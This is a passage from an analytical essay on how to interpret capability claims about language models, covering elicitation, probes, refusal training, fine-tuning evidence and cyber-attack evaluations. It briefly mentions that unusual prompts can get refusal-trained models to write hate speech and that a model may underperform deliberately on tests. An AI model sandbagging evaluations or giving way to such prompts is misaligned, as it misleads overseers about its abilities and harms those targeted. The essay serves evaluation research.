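To avoid using a list like this to excuse every failure, Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as an obstacle only if the failure comes from parts of the system that don't produce its successes. That can be hard to establish. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters, such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that the models had no general competence at analogies.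 Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly unless they could run a program. Both sides could be right, since a model may see the pattern and still be unable to solve the whole puzzle unaided. The reply is convincing only if the models succeed when they have help with the counting. Without such a test, an obstacle is only one possible explanation of a failure, as Nim's vocal tract was.

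Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reasonably conclude in *Deflating Deflationism* that a single failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability. A failure counts against an ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. They discuss the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor counting. This is easy to test by putting a space between the letters. If the model then counts correctly, its earlier mistake wasn't due to an inability to count.

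### The case against a gap of the human kind

Some linguists doubt that the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, start from the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". It is grammatical, but hardly anyone can follow it. Such sentences get harder with each level of nesting, as we should expect if our grammar allows them but our memory can't keep up. If our grammar banned them, we would reject them outright, as we reject "John ate apple the". Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current language models handle these sentences, so they see no sign that the models have competence beyond their performance.

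People can tell what is correct from what is likely. They often make mistakes like "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", but they can recognise them as mistakes. A language model provides probabilities, and it isn't clear that anything in it represents correctness separately.

This second argument weakens the evidence from Hu and Frank. A model may assign a higher probability to "Every child has studied" only because similar phrases are more common in its training data. Ziv and colleagues use the same kind of comparison, but call it an extremely lenient test. Their first argument is less convincing, since Geiping's model did change its answers when it had more time, and Lampinen's models handled nested sentences better after a few examples. But neither result shows that nested sentences are hard for models because of a shortage of time or memory, as seems to be the case for people.

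*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that researchers may apply a double standard, expecting a network to be nearly perfect before they credit it with human-like competence while ignoring the mistakes people make. If competing circuits sometimes disrupt a model's grammar, it may be fair to discount some of its errors, just as they discount people's. And if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists usually assume, then human errors in a matching experiment should count too.

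Much of this dispute is about whether language models can help explain the human mind, but a model can have an ability without doing that. A bad prompt can mask a model's ability to translate even if the model has no human grammar or human memory. The model only needs to translate well under other conditions and to fail with this prompt for a reason unrelated to translating.

### Information that the output leaves out

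Researchers can also look for competence inside a model. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, studied whether models recognise what a request calls for. They classified each request by three questions:

1. Does it need information from outside the model?
2. Does it need calculation or comparison, and not just a lookup?
3. Does it ask for a change in the world, such as a booking?

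Researchers trained probes on the internal states of four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to answer three questions about a request. They used 1,600 labelled requests for training and 920 others for testing. They also described the three questions to the models, gave them four examples, and asked them to classify the same 920 requests. The probes got all three answers right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests, depending on the model, while the models themselves did so for 54% to 69%. With the Llama model, the probe was right and the model wrong on 29.6% of the requests, and the model was right and the probe wrong on 3.6%.

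The probes' success doesn't show that the models knew the answers and failed to express them. The probes had learned from 1,600 examples, while the models had seen four. Some labels also followed a special convention under which "find a hotel" never counts as asking for a booking, even if the user obviously means to make one. Simple classifiers with the same training, which saw only the words of the requests, got 83% to 86% right, so most of the probes' success didn't require looking inside a model. The better evidence comes from 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes scored 58% to 62% on these and the simple classifiers 36% to 39%, so the internal states do seem to contain something that those classifiers missed.

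A thing can contain information that it can't use. A tree's rings record past droughts, for example, but the tree can't use that record. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use this information when they choose or run tools. To find out, researchers would have to alter the internal states and see whether the models' choices changed.

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, compared what models produce by default with what they produce on request. He asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 300 short stories and pieces of practical advice, all about somebody with a problem. None contained a solution without a proper cause, such as divine intervention or an unexplained coincidence (the 95% confidence interval runs up to 1.2%). When he asked outright for such solutions in 90 separate trials, the three models supplied them 83%,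 87% and 80% of the time.

The study has several weaknesses. Shigemura classified all the responses himself and counted doubtful cases as having a proper cause. He used the public web interfaces, so the exact model versions are unknown, and he didn't plan the 90 extra trials in advance. Listing miracles is also a different task from writing a story that ends with one. Nobody had asked for a miracle in the first 300 prompts, so the models didn't fail at anything, though he describes the result as suppression. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that an evaluator who had read only those 300 responses might have thought the models couldn't produce such solutions, even though they did when asked.

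### Outdated models and weak tests

Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do. When published studies do little of it, their readers may underestimate the models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education and other fields. They compared models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. That is about 30% more than the difference in score between Claude Opus 4.5 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lag was growing by about four points a year, and GPT-4o was still the most commonly tested model in papers from the first quarter of 2026.

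The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that did give a date, and whose model had a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. Few papers described the test conditions fully. Among those with available full text, only 21% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and about 6% of the papers on models that could use tools reported whether the models had any.

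These are two different problems. An old model's failure at a diagnosis may be good evidence about that model, and the mistake is to apply it to a newer one. If a new model fails because its reasoning mode was off, the test has hidden an ability the model has. The audit doesn't show how often either problem led to a false conclusion, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, and a paper may have used good conditions without reporting them. They found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones.

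### A model that has learned to refuse

Most chatbots have been trained to refuse certain requests. In a common method, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide changes to the chatbot. Suppose a model could write fluent hate speech before this training and now refuses to. It resembles Lehrer's man with the phobia, who might take a red sweet if he tried but can't bring himself to try.

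For real models, CAMA gives a clear answer, because one suitable prompt is enough to reveal an ability. Refusal training is imperfect, so an unusual prompt can often get the model to try to write hate speech, and if it then does so reliably, it had the ability all along. Harding and Sharadin give further reasons to think that refusal training leaves most abilities intact. It changes the network far less than the original training did, the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs, and further training can easily undo it, even when nobody intends that.

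Perfect training is the harder case. Harding and Sharadin doubt that "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true or false here, partly because we can't easily imagine this model trying. We can imagine Lehrer's man trying, because he would be the same person without his phobia. But if no prompt can make the model try, we have to imagine changing its numerical settings, which on their view would give us a different model. It therefore seems best to say that the perfectly trained model is unable to write hate speech, although a very similar model is able to. How similar the two models are matters to anyone who has a copy of the network and can retrain it.

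A model may also underperform deliberately, and then, too, a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### What further training proves

If a model fails under every prompt that an evaluator tries, she can train it a little more and test it again. This produces a new model, so its success doesn't strictly prove that the old one had the ability. Harding and Sharadin regard success as indirect evidence that the old model had it if the extra training used very little computing power compared with the original training. They suggest that the amount needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

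If a man says he speaks no Finnish and then chats fluently after a ten-minute lesson, he must have known Finnish already, because nobody could learn the language in ten minutes. The same reasoning applies to a model that refuses to translate Finnish words. Suppose an evaluator trains it on 100 words and their translations, then tests it on 1,900 others, and it gets 90% right. The 100 examples didn't contain those translations, and most words can't be worked out from other words. So the model must already have known the vocabulary, and the training taught it only to answer. If the evaluator had trained it on all 2,000 words, the same score would show nothing about what it knew before.

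Whether success after a small amount of training shows that a model already had an ability therefore depends on the task. A hundred examples may be enough to teach a simple rule from scratch, such as a code that replaces each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, so a model that succeeds on new messages may not have known the code before. One check is to give the same training to a similar model that certainly lacked the ability. For a task in Finnish, this could be a model whose original training data contained no Finnish. If that model does just as well afterwards, the extra training probably taught the task.

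For many tasks there will be no sharp line between revealing an ability and teaching it. A few dozen examples might teach a model only the format of the answers, while several thousand might also fill gaps in what it knows, and a higher score doesn't show how much each contributed. Looking inside the model can sometimes help. In Nanda's small network, researchers could see that the general method for addition was in place before scores on new sums improved, so the last stage of training removed an obstacle rather than adding the method. Nobody can yet do this for most abilities of large models.

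If a model still fails after further training, that is some evidence that it lacked the ability, but the training examples may have been too few or badly chosen. The evidence is stronger if the same training works on another model whose ability had been hidden in the same way, because the evaluator then knows that the training can uncover the ability.

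## Which notion of ability should ground a capability claim

Suppose an evaluator has 500 short computer programs, each with one security flaw, and wants to know whether a language model can find the flaws. When she asks for the flaw with no examples, the model names it in 20 programs (4%) and usually describes what the program does instead. When she puts five worked examples about other programs before the question, the model names the flaw in 460 programs (92%). The company that owns the model sells it only with a filter that blocks every question about security flaws, so customers get a correct answer 0% of the time.

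If "It can do the task" is about the product, filter included, every analysis says no, because the product never succeeds. The analyses disagree about the network without the filter:

| Analysis | "The network can do the task" | What we still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility (Lewis, Kratzer) | True, even with the plain prompt | Whether to rank lucky successes below the rest |
| Guarantee (Brown) | False, even with the examples | Whether to tolerate some failures, as Storrs-Fox does |
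| Conditional | Depends | What counts as trying, and which prompt is in place |
| Act conditional (Mandelkern and colleagues) | Depends | Whether adding the examples is an available action, although the evaluator does it |
| Disposition (Fara) | Depends | Whether the plain prompt masks a disposition or the examples create one |
| Success rate (Jaster) | Depends | How many relevant situations include the examples, and what rate is enough |
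| Potentiality (Vetter) | True | Very little, since one possible success is enough |
| Two-way power (Steward) | False if the past settles the output | Whether the random draws are really open |
| Causal sufficiency (Santorio) | Neither true nor false | Whether the random draws belong to the network |
| CAMA | True | Whether 92% is reliable enough, and whether the outputs are directed at the task |

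Most of these verdicts depend on which results count, so an evaluator who has chosen an analysis still needs a standard for deciding that. On Jaster's view, for example, the network's success rate is 48% if half of the relevant situations include the worked examples, and 83% if nine in ten do. Two people who accept her view could therefore disagree about this network, while a follower of Lewis and a defender of CAMA would agree that it can do the task.

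### Four standards

One standard is the best performance that anyone can elicit from a network, so that a poor prompt doesn't count against it. Suppose a company instead credited its network with a 4% success rate on a task, and a week later a customer raised that rate by adding examples to the prompt. The company would have to say that the network had gained an ability, even though its weights hadn't changed.

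One problem with this standard is that a prompt can teach a model a new ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can add, and that can also multiply if its prompt fully explains how to do so by adding. It is unclear whether that prompt reveals an ability or supplies one. Five examples could hardly teach a network what insecure programs look like, but they could easily show it that the evaluator wants a flaw and not a description. As with the Finnish vocabulary, the evaluator could check this by giving examples of one kind of flaw and testing the network on others.

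Someone who prefers reliable performance in deployment can answer that a success in the laboratory doesn't help a customer. Deployment is also easier to test, because the company knows which filter, settings and hidden instructions are in place, while the search for the best prompt has no clear stopping point. But by this standard, the network would gain an ability whenever the company switched the filter off. The standard would also mislead anyone worried about theft of the network, since a thief could run it without the filter.

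A third standard requires the right mechanism inside the network. Anwar and colleagues contrast two conceptions of capability that help to explain what this adds. They write the domain conception as

f|_A ≈ g

where f is the model, g is a function that does the task perfectly, and A is a set of inputs. The formula means that the model's outputs are close to the perfect ones for inputs in A. Our network meets it if A contains only prompts with worked examples, and fails it if A includes the plain prompts too. How the network arrives at its outputs makes no difference.

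On the internal-computation conception, a model has a capability if it contains a circuit that performs the task, even if the circuit is never active. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular calculation. If the network detects the flaw internally and then writes a description of the program anyway, it has the capability even on the attempts that fail. The best argument for this conception is that a circuit might come into use after a little further training, so knowing about it gives earlier warning than any test of outputs. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can't yet apply the idea easily. The conception also seems too broad. A network might contain a circuit that adds correctly but doesn't affect anything the network writes, and it would be odd to say that this network can add when no prompt could get a sum out of it.

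The remaining option is to choose the standard according to the claim's purpose. People already use "can" this way in conversation, since friends planning a party and a ballet teacher may need different things from a pianist. But a company could choose its purpose after seeing the results, and truthfully quote 92% to investors and 0% to a regulator. Purpose can therefore determine the standard only if the speaker states the standard and the conditions, so that people with other purposes can see what the figure leaves out.

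### Relying on a system

People who rely on a system need to know how it performs in the conditions where they will use it. A software company that always includes the worked examples can expect the network to miss about 80 flaws in every 1,000 programs, if the programs resemble those in the test. Whether the company can accept this depends partly on which flaws the network misses.

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that predictable failures matter more here than a high average. They compare a system to a high jumper who clears every bar up to two metres and none above it. We can predict that she will fail at three metres. We couldn't if we knew only that she had cleared 85% of her attempts, because we wouldn't know how high the bars were. If our network fails only on programs longer than 200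 lines, the company can give those to a human reviewer. If its failures are scattered, someone has to check every program, and a network that found only 85% of the flaws but failed predictably might save more work.

To make such predictions, Prunty and colleagues profiled six AI systems on 18 cognitive capabilities, such as working memory, and asked 410 employees how important each was for their work. They combined the profiles and ratings into suitability scores. The scores don't show whether a system reaches the level a job requires, so a system could score well overall while lacking an essential capability. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to decide where to run a trial, rather than to replace one.

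The success rates of current AI systems may fall less steadily with difficulty than the high jumper's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which an OpenAI model looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category. The difficulty labels therefore had some predictive value, but a buyer who expected the model to do better on medium challenges than on hard ones would have been wrong.

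### Warning of a danger

A capability claim meant as a warning requires much less reliability. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. That success rate would be too low for a security tester, but it is enough for a warning because an intruder may need to get in only once.

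For a danger of this kind, the right standard is the best elicited performance, and the threshold should be low. Even the plain prompt's 4% success rate might be worth a warning if an attacker can make many attempts. The threshold should be higher if failures hurt the attacker, for instance if a failed break-in alerts the victim.

Reports can mix the standard of succeeding at least once with the standard for reliance, which is how often a system succeeds. Irregular gives GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios as 59%, and also reports that it solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges (about 91%) "at least once". These figures don't show that the model is more reliable on the smaller challenges, because it may have solved some of them on only one attempt out of many.

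### Explaining and comparing

Suppose two networks both find 92% of the flaws. One follows how data moves through a program, and the other looks for the names of functions that programmers often misuse. If somebody renamed the functions, only the first would still succeed. The third standard is the right one for explaining how either network works, because the explanation has to mention the mechanism. This standard also helps interpret the plain prompt's 4%. A low score could mean that a capability works well but the model seldom uses it, or that the capability works badly. Anwar and colleagues suggest that studying circuits could separate these cases.

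A rival network that scores 60% with any prompt would easily beat ours on the plain prompt and lose just as clearly when each has its best prompt. The second result is the better guide to which network has more ability, but only if the evaluator has searched equally hard for each network's best prompt. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the AI Security Institute acknowledged that its tests may slightly underestimate models with openly available weights, because nobody had tuned those models for the tests.

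The Institute also couldn't tell whether models failed its long attack simulations because they lacked hacking skills or because they couldn't keep to a plan. Anwar and colleagues discuss a third conception of capability that might help separate such causes. Psychologists give many people many tests and look for a few underlying factors that account for most of the differences in their scores, and researchers could do the same with many models. If hacking and planning turned out to be separate factors, two models with the same total score could differ on both. But Anwar and colleagues warn that a factor may not correspond to anything we would call a capability, and that a familiar name for it could mislead people. The factors may also change when new models are added.

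No single standard works well for all four uses, so the best policy is to go by purpose, provided the speaker uses the purpose to choose one of the other three standards and says which one.

### Why "unable" is harder to support

Let B be a set of background conditions, such as a prompt and its settings. If we go by the best elicited performance, the two claims are:

- **Able:** there is some B under which the network does the task reliably.
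- **Unable:** for every B, the network doesn't do the task reliably under B.

The evaluator established the first claim with a single prompt, but to establish the second she would have to rule out every prompt. If the network fails with one prompt on 300 randomly drawn programs in a row, she can be 95% confident that its success rate with that prompt is below about 1%. But she would learn little about other prompts, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts that are exactly 20 tokens long. If she had stopped after the plain prompt, she might have concluded that the network couldn't find flaws.

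An ability also requires a single wording that works for enough of the programs. It is not enough that, for each program, some wording gets the network to name the flaw. That is nearly always true, because the wording may include the answer. To deny the ability, the evaluator must therefore show that every wording fails on too many programs, though different wordings may fail on different programs.

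Some positive claims are also hard to support. Anwar and colleagues distinguish claims that a capability is completely absent, partly present or robustly present. A few successes may be enough to show that it is partly present, provided that they aren't flukes. A claim that it is robustly present covers every input in some domain, including untested ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that mathematical methods might extend test results to untested inputs, and they leave open how to prove that a capability is absent without testing everything.

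Wang's logic of inability has the same reversal of quantifiers, since a group is unable to ensure an outcome if every joint action has some response that defeats it. Two of the laws that Wang proves are useful for evaluators:

1. If a group is unable to ensure an outcome, so is every smaller group within it. The reverse fails. If a safe opens only with two keys, neither keyholder can open it alone, but they can open it together.
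2. If a group is unable to ensure a weaker outcome, it is unable to ensure a stronger one. A network that can't reliably tell which half of a program contains the flaw can't reliably give its exact position. But a network that can't give the exact position may still be able to pick the right half.

By the first law, showing that the network alone can't do something doesn't show that the network with a skilled user and a set of tools can't do it. It is better to test the largest combination likely to occur, because if that combination can't do something, its parts can't either.

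However, "unable to ensure" is a weak safety claim. If we treat chance as another player, a network that writes working malware in 92% of its attempts is unable to ensure that it writes working malware, because chance can always make an attempt fail. Wang therefore warns against reading such a formula as a complete guarantee of safety. That guarantee requires the stronger claim that no combination of the players' actions leads to harm, which in Wang's logic is equivalent to saying that the group of all the players is unable to bring the harm about. The logic also covers only a single step and leaves out learning and resource limits, so it can't express that a network unable to do something today may be able to do it after more training.

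We can sometimes support a claim of inability with an argument that covers all conditions. For example, a network that produces only text can't lift a box by itself, whatever the prompt, and it can't predict a fair dice roll better than chance if it has no information about the roll. We have no such argument for most tasks of interest, such as finding flaws in programs, so an evaluator can report only that she didn't find the ability under the conditions she tested.

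### "Can" in rules and safety frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out when the company's models need stronger safeguards, states its thresholds in terms of what a model "can" do. As OpenAI described it in August 2026, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The wording is fairly specific about the targets and the help allowed, but it doesn't include a success rate. A model that broke into each of many such systems once in twenty attempts would meet the threshold if "can" means succeeding occasionally, but not if it means succeeding reliably. Because the threshold is meant to warn of danger, the more lenient reading seems better.

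OpenAI also wrote that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It lacked the evidence to say that Astra didn't have the ability, but it was not claiming that Astra did. OpenAI responded by testing its safeguards and security more heavily, which is reasonable when inability is hard to establish and a mistake could be very harmful.

Laws can refer to measurements instead of saying what a system can do. Carro and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks in several key provisions. A regulator can apply a benchmark without settling what an ability is, but the legal result then depends on the prompt and the scoring rule. For example, if a rule covered models that find at least half of the flaws in our 500 programs, it would cover the same network only when the network was tested with the worked examples.

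### What a complete claim states

What a capability claim means depends on the test conditions, as the AI Security Institute's tests of December 2026 show. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and says the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, but no security team was watching and a setup error gave it a head start.

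These results are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, without safeguards, can break into that network from that starting point when nobody is defending it. They don't show that a customer could do the same with the public version, or that the model would get past an alert security team. Twelve successes in 12 runs are also compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, which supports the claim that it didn't break in much better than the claim that it can't.

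Stating the conditions needn't take much space. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the Institute's estimate that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The same sentence gives the required reliability (80%) and the limit on how much text a model could use (2.5 million tokens).

Carro and colleagues list what a description of an evaluation should cover, including the exact version of the system, the settings and tools, the task, what counts as a good answer, how the evaluator measures it, and what she compares it with. A capability claim needs these too, along with its intended use and some account of how hard the evaluator searched for better conditions:

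| What to state | For the network that finds flaws |
|---|---|
| Subject | This version of the network, without the company's filter |
| Task | Naming the flaw in short programs that each have exactly one |
| Conditions | Five worked examples in the prompt, fixed sampling settings, no tools |
| Success | The answer matches the known flaw on the first attempt |
| Result | 460 of 500 programs (92%) |
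| Comparison | 20 of 500 (4%) with a plain prompt |
| Search | Two prompts tried |
| Use | Estimating what the network could do if somebody ran it without the filter |

The entry for the search is the easiest to leave out, but it matters most for negative claims. If the evaluator had tried only the plain prompt, she could still have accurately reported, "The network found 4% of the flaws, and we tried one prompt."
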